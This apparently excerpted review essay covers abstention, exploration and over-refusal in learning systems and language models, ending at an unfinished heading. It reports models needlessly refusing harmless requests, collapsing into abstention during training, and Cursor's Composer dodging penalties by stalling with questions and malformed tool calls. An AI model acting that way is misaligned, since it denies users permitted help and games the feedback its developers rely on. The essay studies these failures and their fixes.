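Suppose the blood program has seen samples at 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The cut-off could lie in any of five gaps, and each gap has one bracket. When a sample arrives at 0.5, only the bracket for the gap between 0.4 and 0.7 abstains. The abstaining share is 20%, which is below the threshold of one half, so the program has to answer. Two brackets give yes and two give no, so the program is as likely to be wrong as right, but the label will count against two brackets either way.

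The program did not need labels to reach this point. Each new case splits a gap, which makes the brackets more definite. Montasser proves that after m ordinary cases, the probability that any given bracket abstains on the next ordinary case is at most on the order of (log T)/m, no matter how many hostile cases the adversary has mixed in. At the end of each block, the algorithm discards what it learned from labels and keeps only the unlabelled cases.

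Blanchard and colleagues' method for censored feedback also keeps every case, without its label. They explain that keeping only the labelled cases would not work, because the learner chose to answer those cases and so they no longer represent the ordinary population. A bank would make this mistake if it studied only its own borrowers.

If some rule fits all the answers, Montasser's algorithm gives on the order of T^α wrong answers and T^(1−α) needless abstentions over T rounds, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the set of rules. Setting α to 1/2 makes both about √T, or 1,000 in a million rounds. If no rule fits, the guarantee covers only the wrong answers beyond those the best rule would have given on the cases the learner answered. This excess is about √(T^(1+α)), so setting α to 1/3 makes both the excess and the needless abstentions about T^(2/3), or 10,000 in a million rounds.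 These rates are the same as with full feedback, apart from constants and a smaller term.

The bank does not quite fit this model. The blood program gets a label whether it answers yes or no, but the bank learns nothing after it says no. A wrong refusal looks the same to the bank as an abstention, so these guarantees do not apply to it unless somebody else reports what happened to the people it refused.

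### Errors that no algorithm can avoid

Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that for some very simple sets of rules, any learner that does not know the population makes on the order of √T errors, counting both kinds. Their example uses a tree in which every node has many children. The correct answer is yes for nodes on one hidden path from the root and no for all others.

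Suppose a run of a million rounds is divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In each block, the learner sees random picks from the 1,000 children of one node on the path, and exactly one of those children is also on the path. One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary cases, and the adversary supplies the rest. Until the child on the path turns up, any child the learner has not seen before has about a one in 1,000 chance of being it, so the learner runs that risk of being wrong if it answers no. If it abstains, there is also a one in 1,000 chance that this is the ordinary block and the abstention is needless. Whatever it does, it can expect on the order of 1,000 such errors over the whole run, and nothing it learns in one block helps it in the next.

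A learner can trade wrong answers for needless abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) shows that for any α, some adversary forces an average of at least T^α/32 wrong answers or T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions over T rounds. With α at 1/3, a learner that averages three wrong answers in a million rounds against such an adversary must abstain needlessly at least 5,000 times on average. A high rate of needless abstention is not by itself a sign that a learner is stuck, because the learner may have to abstain that often to make very few mistakes.

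Both lower bounds hold even if the learner sees every label, so censoring does not cause these errors. With censored feedback, Blanchard and colleagues come within a constant factor of the best possible trade-off, provided that the adversary fixes its cases in advance and the run is long enough. In this model, hiding the labels of abstained cases does little damage, far less than not knowing which cases are ordinary.

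### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Users can rate a language model's answer only if the model gives it. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, propose a method that uses these ratings to learn when to reply "I don't know". The model answers if its confidence score reaches a threshold, which the method adjusts to keep the share of wrong answers near a target.

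Always abstaining would meet the target by definition, so Lee and colleagues also penalize abstentions. With a target of 10% and a weight of 100 on errors, the relative penalties are 0 for a right answer, 100 for a wrong one and 11 for an abstention. Answering is then better than abstaining when the chance of error is below 11%.

The method also learns more from each rating. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the confidence score is 0.7 and the user gives a thumbs-down. Any threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same answer, so the rating counts against all of them. If the threshold had been 0.8, the method would have abstained and learned only that every threshold above 0.7 leads to an abstention, not whether the withheld answer was right. With 100 possible thresholds, sharing evidence in this way makes the regret bound ten times smaller, the same order as for a learner that sees the correct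 answer every time.

The method draws its threshold at random in each round, using weights based on past losses, so it still occasionally tries low thresholds after a run of bad ratings. In tests with GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.1, it controlled the error rate while answering a competitive share of questions. But it adjusts only the threshold, so a model that is wrong about a fact stays wrong about it, even if the method learns to withhold the answer.

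### Varied situations as a substitute for exploration

Some learners get the evidence they need without a penalty or rule that makes them act. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a greedy learner that picks treatment A or B for each patient. Suppose B's advantage over A is b·x, where x is a patient measurement spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the learner has to estimate b. Unless its estimate is exactly zero, B looks better for half of the patients and A for the other half, so the learner keeps using both treatments and getting evidence about each. Because the same formula applies to every patient, results from some patients correct the estimates for the rest.

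Bastani and colleagues prove that with two options and enough variety of this kind, the greedy learner's regret grows as slowly as that of the best algorithms. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) has a similar result for a learner judged by its average regret over a prior. Patients must vary enough that each option looks best for a wide range of them, whatever the current estimates are. This condition fails if the learner can underrate a treatment for everyone at once. For example, if the learner estimates B's advantage as b·x − 2, with b between −2 and 2, B looks worse for every patient, so nobody gets it.

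Researchers disagree about how often real situations are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison on 524 public datasets in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. Banihashem and colleagues call the assumptions behind the proofs very strong. The comparison suggests that exploration is often unnecessary, but a greedy algorithm could do well on average and still fail permanently in a few cases. Bastani and colleagues propose guarding against such failures by starting greedily and switching to an algorithm that explores if a statistical test shows that some option is not getting varied enough evidence.

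A variety of situations can even hurt learning when evidence from one situation does not apply to another. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) considers a learner that must earn a minimum revenue from every arm. If there is only one situation, this requirement makes even a greedy learner try all the arms. But if there are two, the learner can meet the minimum by using each arm only in the situation where it earns 1, and never discover that swapping the arms would earn 2 from each.

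### When abstaining costs nothing

An abstaining learner can recover under censored feedback if ordinary cases keep arriving, evidence from one case bears on others, and the learner sometimes answers before it is certain. Each wrong answer must also be tolerable. A guarantee that limits wrong answers to about 1,000 in a million may suit a spam filter, but it is useless if a single wrong answer could be fatal.

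The learner also needs a reason to answer. Suppose the blood program considers just two rules, which give opposite results for every sample, and it gives the false one a probability of 70%. One answer, followed by its label, would show which rule is true. By its own estimate, the program has a 30% chance of getting that answer wrong, and after that it would never be wrong again.

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries none, answering has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the program always abstains and keeps its false belief. Making the program patient or indifferent to unknown odds does not help, because information cannot reduce a penalty that is already zero. This harms the people waiting for their results. If each abstention instead carries a penalty of 0.01, abstaining for the rest of the run adds up to more than 0.3 once more than 30 rounds remain, so the program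 answers and corrects itself.

Ideally, a designer would penalize only needless abstentions, as the model of Goel and colleagues does when it counts errors. But nobody tells the learner which cases are ordinary, so it cannot count its needless abstentions. A practical penalty has to apply to every abstention, including those on hostile cases, where abstaining was right.

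## Does rewarding abstention freeze a language model during training?

Developers who train a language model to say "I don't know" have to decide what an abstention is worth. If it earns no more than a wrong answer, the model does best by always guessing. Several research groups therefore use a three-way reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that would be right with probability q then expects

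q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

from answering, so abstaining pays whenever q is below one half. This is a sensible rule for a model that already knows q. A model that is still learning may instead come to abstain on nearly everything, including questions it could answer.

### Eight answers to one question

A common training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The model answers a question several times, say eight, and a grader gives each answer a reward. The training program then computes

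signal = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

for each answer. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive signal more likely and answers with a negative signal less likely.

| The eight answers | Signal for each abstention | Signal for each correct answer | Signal for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 abstentions | 0 | – | – |
| 7 abstentions, 1 correct | −0.38 | +2.65 | – |
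| 7 abstentions, 1 wrong | +0.38 | – | −2.65 |
| 4 abstentions, 4 wrong | +1 | – | −1 |
| 4 abstentions, 1 correct, 3 wrong | +0.38 | +1.89 | −1.13 |

If all eight answers to a question are abstentions, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens more often as the model abstains more. When it abstains 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain any attempt (1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.08). At 99.9%, fewer than 1% do.

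Each of the rare attempts has a large effect, however. A lone correct answer gets a signal of √7, or about 2.65, and a lone wrong one gets −2.65. If the model would be right 90% of the time, nine out of ten lone attempts push it towards answering. For a question that the model can answer, considered by itself, abstention is therefore not permanent, but the model recovers slowly because attempts are so rare.

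### A model that stopped answering

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on factual questions with GRPO and the three-way reward, and observed what they call an "abstention trap". With 64 questions in each training batch, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. Accuracy also dropped early with batches of 128 and 256 questions, but less severely.

They trace the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these made up most of the mixed groups that affect how often the model abstains. An abstention always scores above the average in such a group. Rewarding it only slightly more than a wrong answer doesn't help, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With four wrong answers and four abstentions, an abstention's signal is +1 whether the gap in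 reward is 1 or 0.01.

The damage varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's correct answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9% and its wrong answers from 55.3% to 11.5%, a trade-off many users would welcome. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, and it abstained 83% of the time.

Gao and colleagues propose rewarding an abstention only if none of the answers in the group is correct. Otherwise, it is penalized as much as a wrong answer. In a first stage, the reward for half the training questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups containing only errors and abstentions give no training signal. Llama trained this way answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly.

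When they used that simpler reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether. It never started again in the second stage, because it produced no abstentions for the new reward to reinforce. The same method can therefore freeze a model in either bold or cautious behaviour.

### How weak questions silence strong ones

A model can stop answering easy questions even if lone attempts at them push it back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens because questions share parameters, so what the model learns from questions it usually gets wrong also changes its behaviour on questions it usually gets right.

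Let p be the probability that the model answers a question, and v the log odds of answering, log(p/(1 − p)). With a penalty of λ for a wrong answer, answering is worth m = q − λ(1 − q) on average. Developers usually add a second penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model, whose log odds were v₀. In the simplest training method, the combined push on v is

p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

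The drift penalty pulls the model back less strongly as it nears complete abstention. The term v − v₀ grows, but the factor p(1 − p) shrinks much faster, from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The push towards abstention and the pull back therefore weaken together. Che and colleagues calculate that, for a β of 0.01, the two would balance only at an answer rate of around 10⁻¹³.

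If every question had its own v, this would do little harm. For a small β, each question would settle on the right side of the threshold. The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering everything would lose score on average.
- The questions share a bounded internal signal that governs whether the model answers.
- Abstaining is one of the actions the model can choose during training.

A simplified case shows how fast the collapse goes. Suppose all questions move together and answering loses M on average. Once p is small, the log odds fall at a rate of Mp, so p itself falls at a rate of Mp². This gives

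p(t) = 1 / (1/p₀ + Mt),

where p₀ is the starting answer rate and t is training time. If M is 1 and p₀ is 0.1, the answer rate falls to 0.01 at t = 90 and 0.001 at t = 990. The average reward, −M·p(t), meanwhile rises from −0.1 to −0.01 and then −0.001. On a training chart this looks like steady improvement.

Che and colleagues prove a more general version of this law for a small model of the decision to answer. The loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, and changing β hardly affects the timing. The model eventually recovers from the collapse because it slowly shifts its few remaining attempts towards questions it gets right, but this can take far longer than a normal training run.

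With GRPO, the loss first falls faster, roughly as 1/t², until the model answers about once per group. After that, most answers are the only one in their group, and the size of the penalty no longer matters. A lone wrong answer gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, because the group's standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. With λ at 4.5, the designers want the model to answer only if it has at least an 82% chance of being right, but once answers are this rare, GRPO encourages it to answer at anything above 50%.

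Some developers discard groups in which every answer gets the same score and sample new ones until the batch is full. This doesn't prevent the collapse. At a 99.9% abstention rate, only about one in 125 groups of eight answers contains an attempt, so the program has to generate about 125 groups for each useful one. The expected progress per generated answer is the same as it would be without discarding.

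### Silenced within ten steps

Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B three times with λ at 4.5. The model got 15–35% of the answers right on four fifths of the training questions and at least 90% on the rest. It had to begin each response with a token for either answering or refusing, which let the researchers read off the exact probability of answering. The runs compared each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation, so GRPO's scaling cannot explain the result.

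On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 the median was at most 0.00002. The model had not lost the knowledge, since it still got 94–97% of these questions right when the experimenters forced it to answer.

A control run removed the reward signal from the weak questions and left everything else unchanged. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is strong evidence that the reward signal from the weak questions had stopped the model from answering the strong ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward signal on a fixed test batch was exactly zero and the pull of the drift penalty was below 10⁻⁹.

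A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps. Its answer rate stayed near one in 10,000 for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. The median on the strong questions, which had started at about 0.56, ended at 1. The mean reached only 0.65, so some of these questions remained mostly unanswered.

The experiment used a harsh penalty and a mixture of questions chosen to meet the conditions for collapse. After correction for grading errors, the model would have been right on about 46% of the training questions. Answering everything would lose an average of about 2 points per question with the penalty λ at 4.5, but only 0.08 with the usual penalty of 1. These runs are therefore weak evidence of how fast a collapse would happen under the standard three-way reward. The runs by Gao and colleagues are better evidence because they used a penalty of 1.

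### Keeping abstention out of training

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to make the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α·Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the developers choose a threshold, and the system abstains whenever c falls below it.

On average, the reward changes with c at a rate of 2(q − c), which pulls the reported confidence towards the true chance of being right. This rate has no factor that shrinks to zero as the model becomes more cautious. The first term is needed because the second alone can reward ignorance. With accurate confidence reports, the second term averages 1 − q + q², which is 0.76 for a model that is right 40% of the time and 0.91 for one that is right 10% of the time. Setting α above 1 removes the incentive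 to stay ignorant.

With α at 2, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence exceeded the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The 7B model ended with 94% accuracy, and its confidence exceeded the threshold on 98% of questions. The confidence figures in these runs came from a simple linear readout of the model's internal state. It is still unknown whether a model could learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

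Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also leave the decision to abstain until after training. In *Knowing When to Quit*, they train a small network to estimate from a model's internal state whether the answer in progress will be correct, and stop the answer if the estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold can be wrong, but developers can change it without retraining the model.

### Where the three-way reward worked

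Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with the three-way reward in *TruthRL* and did not see a collapse. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested models with and without retrieved documents. With documents, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's correct answers on CRAG rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. It abstained on the remaining 24.0%. Rewarding abstention with 0.5 instead of 0 raised the abstention rate to 33.7%. After training, Llama-3.3-70B gave about a third fewer wrong answers and almost as many correct ones as before.

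The results were less favourable for Qwen2.5-7B without documents. Its correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9% and its wrong answers from 48.1% to 8.7%, so it abstained on about two thirds of the questions.

Training did collapse in one variant, where Wei and colleagues replaced the language model grader with a simple rule-based one. The trained model then answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and, by their scores, none correctly, so it abstained on more than 96%. A likely reason is that a rigid grader marks many correct answers wrong, which lowers the apparent chance of success until abstaining earns more reward than answering on almost every question.

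*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the signal for abstentions according to how hard the question seems. It adds 1 − 2s to the signal for each abstention, where s is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. In the group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, s is 0.25 and the signal for abstaining rises from 0.38 to 0.88. In a group with one correct answer and seven abstentions, s is 1 and the signal falls from −0.38 to −1.38. If all eight responses are abstentions, s is undefined and the method changes nothing, so it cannot get a model that has already stopped answering to start again.

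Their models did not collapse either, but the evidence that the adjustment helps is weak. They trained on 656 questions for 20 steps, and each reported result comes from a single run. For Llama, the method beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often in 31 tosses about 36% of the time. They claim in the abstract that the method has the best abstention scores in five of six categories. But in the detailed results, which give one test set per category, it is first or tied for first in two categories for Llama and three for Qwen3-8B.

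Che and colleagues see no contradiction between these successes and their theory. Both groups used a penalty of 1, so GRPO's tendency to treat every penalty as 1 made no difference. Che and colleagues also suggest that answering everything may not have lowered the score on the training questions, especially with retrieved documents. The test figures support this. With documents, Llama began with more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG, but the same model began with far more wrong answers than right ones in the tests by Gao and colleagues.

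Finally, they argue that a collapse would also raise the average reward, so a rising reward is no evidence against one. That is correct, but Wei and colleagues also report more correct answers for Llama with documents, which a collapse cannot produce. Their result for Qwen without documents is harder to interpret. The model began with more wrong answers than right ones and became much more cautious, but it still answered a third of the questions. The first condition for collapse seems to make frequent abstention likely but not to guarantee that the model stops answering altogether.

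### Is this a pessimism trap?

The collapse follows the same loop as a pessimism trap. A model that rarely answers gets little feedback on its answers, so it keeps abstaining.

The cause is different, though. A learner in a pessimism trap avoids an option because it underestimates the option's value. GRPO changes the probabilities of responses directly, without storing an estimate of what answering is worth, so a model can become almost certain to abstain on a question without any false belief about its chances of answering correctly. It learns to abstain by applying accurate evidence about other questions too widely. In that respect, it is closer to the misspecified learner that assumed two treatments succeed equally often.

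The model also still answers occasionally by chance, whereas a greedy learner never returns to an option it has dropped. The 7B model's recovery illustrates this difference. The developers also already have the correct answers to the training questions, so they can get the missing evidence by making the model answer. The collapse is therefore closely related to the pessimism trap but not identical to it, though the two are nearly the same in practice if training ends before the model recovers.

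Nobody has shown how often this happens in large training runs. Che and colleagues note that in a 2025 comparison of more than 36 leading models, at least 33 gave more wrong answers than right ones on a hard factual test. If those models abstained whenever their confidence fell below a fixed level, training them on such questions with the three-way reward would at first push them towards abstaining. But developers choose their own training questions, and most experiments so far use short factual questions and models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

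Developers could settle much of this by keeping the right training records. At each stage of training, they could take a random sample of the questions on which the model abstains, make it answer them, and grade the results. If it gets 80% right under a rule that should make it answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, it has become too cautious. The average reward is not enough to show this, and neither is the share of groups with identical scores, because a group of eight correct answers also gives no signal. Repeating the run without the reward signal from the weak questions would show whether those questions caused the excess caution. Developers would need to do this across several runs, with different penalties and mixtures of questions, and with models that refuse in their own words. The needless refusals that users meet would need a separate test, since they may have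 other causes.

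## Do safety-tuned models in use avoid what would correct them?

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so a model in use can lose a mistaken belief in only two ways. The first is to learn from the results of its actions during a task. Suppose a coding agent wrongly expects a certain command to break a program. If it runs the command and the program still works, the output becomes part of its context, the text it uses to choose its next step, and it can change its plan. But the next user's session starts without that output and with the old belief. Removing the belief for good requires the second way, in which the developer collects evidence and trains a new version.

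Caution could keep a model's errors from being corrected. An agent that never runs a command never sees that it works, and a model that refuses a harmless request gives the developer no answer to grade. Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, might make both problems worse. Researchers have tested how well models explore and how often they refuse, but hardly anyone has tested whether safety training makes errors last.

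### Giving up on the best option

To test exploration within a task, researchers describe a bandit problem in words and ask the model to pick an arm in each round. Early models often explored only if asked to. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 with two prompts. When told to maximize their reward by pulling the best arm, the models often settled on a worse one early. They explored considerably better when told to maximize their reward by finding out which arm was best.

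Training a model on bandit problems raises its reward but can make it stop exploring too soon. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems with five arms and 50 rounds. In their most successful version, the model earned a reward whenever it picked the same arm as the optimistic algorithm UCB. They then tested it on 64 new problems of 300 rounds each.

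| Learner | Average reward per round | Share of rounds on the best arm | Runs without the best arm from round 150 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before bandit training | 0.79 | 63% | 0 of 64 |
| Model after bandit training | 1.05 | 86% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 3 of 64 |
| Greedy learner | 1.01 | 72% | 16 of 64 |

The untrained model never abandoned the best arm, but it also kept pulling bad ones. The trained model did better on average and failed completely in a few runs. The difference between its six failures and UCB's three could easily be chance, but the model's written reasoning suggests that its failures would last longer. UCB gives each arm the score

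average + C·√(log t / N),

where t is the number of the round and N is how often the learner has tried the arm. In 98% of its explanations, the trained model used a different formula:

average + C·√(log(N + 1) / N).

Suppose C is 0.5 and an arm averaged 0.3 in its only two trials, while the favourite averages 1. Under UCB, the neglected arm's score rises from about 1.00 in round 50 to 1.14 in round 300, which is high enough that UCB tries it again. Under the model's formula, the score stays at 0.67 for as long as the model ignores the arm. The model didn't follow its formula exactly and often made arithmetic mistakes, but when it departed from the formula, it usually picked the arm with the best average.

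### When a name replaces a trial

Options in real tasks have names, and a model may judge an option by its name without trying it. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on a ten-round problem with three options whose fixed rewards were 75, 50 and 25, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. In one scenario, the model recommended clothes to users, and the options were named either with random strings or "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward". The researchers sometimes swapped the highest and lowest labels. They scored regret from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst.

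| Learner | Random names | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With swapped labels, OLMo chose the worst option in every round of all ten runs. It received 25 each time, which did not contradict the option's label, and it never tried the option labeled "Lowest Reward", which would have given it 75. This is a pessimism trap, but it comes from a prior belief about the words in the labels.

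Trusting such an explicit label at first is reasonable, since people who set a task usually mean what they write. But weaker hints also misled some models. When the best item had a name like "terrible" and the worst a name like "excellent", OLMo's regret was 0.90 and Qwen's 0.34, while Gemini's stayed at 0.15. Gemini had the most trouble, with a regret of 0.56, when the names were real garments and the user's climate pointed to the wrong one. The comparison between models is not quite fair, because Gemini could reason for as long as it needed, while the other two had only 150 tokens (roughly a hundred words).

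When the labels were swapped, warning OLMo that names might mislead and telling it to explore cut its regret from 1.00 to 0.25. The warning alone cut it only to 0.87. When the labels were correct, the warning and instruction together raised regret from 0 to 0.16, because OLMo had nothing to learn by exploring.

When Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, which leaves the problem mathematically the same, OLMo's regret with swapped labels fell to 0.38. They suggest that models expect rewards in a certain range and try other options when a reward falls below it. A greedy learner that starts with an estimate of 0 for every option would behave similarly, since a negative first reward would make every untried option look better.

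### Choosing what to look at

Some failures to find evidence don't come from seeking rewards or avoiding losses. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the odd one out. Pressing a button carries no penalty, so the player has no reason to avoid any of them.

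People succeeded in about 61% of games, roughly as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. A perfect player would succeed in 67.8%. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how much of each model's shortfall came from pressing the wrong buttons and how much from misreading the results. In the eight models tested with both shorter and longer reasoning, longer reasoning cut the loss from misreading by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. Every model was worse than people at choosing what evidence to gather, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one.

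An agent also has to keep the evidence it finds. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that models had previously handled long coding sessions by summarizing earlier work, and that each summary could lose the reason a fix had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of the session. This should stop an agent from repeating failed experiments, but it provides no evidence about options the agent never tried.

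These exploration tests do not show how the leading models of late 2026 behave. Austin and colleagues' results for Gemini, a small model in its series, already look much better than those for the other two models. The tests also provide little evidence about safety training, because greed, prior beliefs and poor choice of evidence could explain all the failures.

### Risk-taking before and after training

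To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) compared models this way to study attitudes to risk. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on about 60 examples each of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They then asked it 100 times how much of $10 it would put into a bet with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it.

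The average stake fell from $6.98 to $1.82 after training on all three kinds of examples. Training on only the harmlessness examples lowered it to $5.00, and on only the helpfulness examples to $4.98, so the harmlessness examples were not the only cause. The effect was also hard to reverse. When the researchers told each model to be risk-loving, the one trained on all three kinds still invested the least.

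The bet is fair, so staking less on it loses nothing on average. A choice between a US stock fund and government bonds was more realistic. The proportion of money put into the fund fell from 54% to 35% with figures from ordinary years, and from 43% to 4% with figures from recessions.

The model was told the odds of the bet but never the outcome. The experiment therefore measured aversion to known risks in one small model. It did not test whether the model would avoid options with unknown odds, or keep avoiding a good option in a repeated task. Both behaviors would fit the theory of self-confirming errors, but they remain inferences.

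*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) tests whether models solve problems better by looking for new approaches or by refining a few they already have. Refinement mostly helped or made no difference to models that had been through instruction or reward training, but it often worsened the results of base models, which had not. The paper's explanation is that base models still have many workable approaches to discover, and refinement takes time away from finding them. If so, later training may narrow what a model tries. But that training had many aims besides safety, and the search took place in the model's own reasoning, where a failed attempt harms nobody.

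### What developers can learn from a refusal

Unlike the bank with its rejected applicants, a developer can often tell that a refused request was harmless by reading it, without making the model answer. But the developer has to look for these needless refusals, because a system that learns only from users' reactions to completed work will miss them.

Composer, a coding model made by Cursor, avoided what would correct it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains the model on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write.

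The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if the developers had not changed the reward. They noticed the fall because they monitored that share separately. Earlier, they had discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. Composer then began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. The developers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

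Safety training did not cause either problem. The incentive was the same as when training scores abstention as zero and a wrong answer as negative. The case is useful because it comes from a product in use, where retraining every few hours reinforced the avoidance until the developers looked at a different measure.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Rates of needless refusal vary widely between models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download. On OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the rate ranged from 0.26% for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 40.70% for Airavata-7B, an Indian model. Llama-3-8B's rate was 11.12%. When a user wrote that Judaism was their heritage and they were proud to be Jewish, the model replied that it could not give a response that might seem discriminatory.

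A model that refuses more harmless requests is not necessarily safer. Across the 21 models, the correlation between needless refusal and compliance with harmful requests was −0.03, or practically zero. Airavata still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80% of the harmless ones and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. A model can therefore be safe without at least some of these needless refusals.

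The audit also found that refusal rates changed little within a model family. On another test, Llama-2-7B refused 6.62% of harmless prompts and the later Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61%, while rates for Qwen models stayed low. This could mean that errors survive retraining because developers never see the evidence against them. Al Hasan and Biswas offer the simpler explanation that developers keep similar training goals across generations. Their data cover too few generations to show which explanation is right. The benchmark consists of requests that are likely to provoke a refusal, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower.

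### Correction from outside

Safety training can cause needless refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and Zhang measured refusals before and after safety training in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts that use role play or invented settings to get a model to answer a harmful request. Each jailbreak had worked on the model in some attempts and failed in others. They trained the model to respond with one of its own safe answers.

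After training on safety examples, the success rate of jailbreaks on one test fell from 11.5% to 2–3% in the larger model and from 20.1% to about 1% in the smaller one. But refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from about 5% to 32–55%. Training on the same number of ordinary prompts raised neither refusal rate by more than about 10 percentage points, so the safety examples caused most of the increase.

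The researchers then added a correction. They took prompts that looked like jailbreaks but that the dataset's makers had marked as harmless, and had the original model answer each one four times. If any answer was not a refusal, they used one such answer as a training example. When they alternated these examples with the safety examples, refusals of harmless jailbreak-like prompts fell to 30–51% in the larger model and 52–72% in the smaller one. The success rate of jailbreaks rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

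The correction required someone outside the model to judge the prompts harmless first. It was also incomplete, because refusals stayed well above their original level. One possible reason is that the method discards any prompt the model refuses all four times.

The larger model refused about 9% of the prompts all four times. It refused 17.5% of the time overall, so if refusals were equally likely on every prompt, it would have refused only about one prompt in a thousand all four times. Refusals must therefore be concentrated on certain prompts, and the prompts it refused every time account for about half of all its refusals. Those prompts supply no training examples, though examples from similar prompts may still help.

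The problem would be worse if developers sampled answers from a model that already refused too much. A model that refuses 84% of the time, as the larger one did after safety training, would refuse all four attempts on about half of the prompts, or on more of them if its refusals are concentrated on certain prompts. This is an inference, since Gupta and colleagues sampled from the original model. More samples would help, because if the model refuses a prompt 99% of the time, four attempts have a 4% chance of producing a usable answer and 64 attempts have a 47% chance. Developers could also write the missing answers themselves or take them from another model.

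Another correction is to reword the safety examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided typical refusals into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that follow. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on both parts and another on the reasons alone. The first version answered 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the second answered 71%. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the first apologized and warned about possible harm, while the second gave instructions.

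Both versions complied with only 2% of harmful requests on one test. On another, compliance rose from 2% to 6% with the reasons alone. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase encourages a model to rely on superficial features of a request, such as the words "blow up". On this account, the model refuses because it generalizes badly from its training examples, not because it lacks feedback. The lack of feedback might still explain why an error persists if nobody checks the refused questions.

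### Leading models that guess too much

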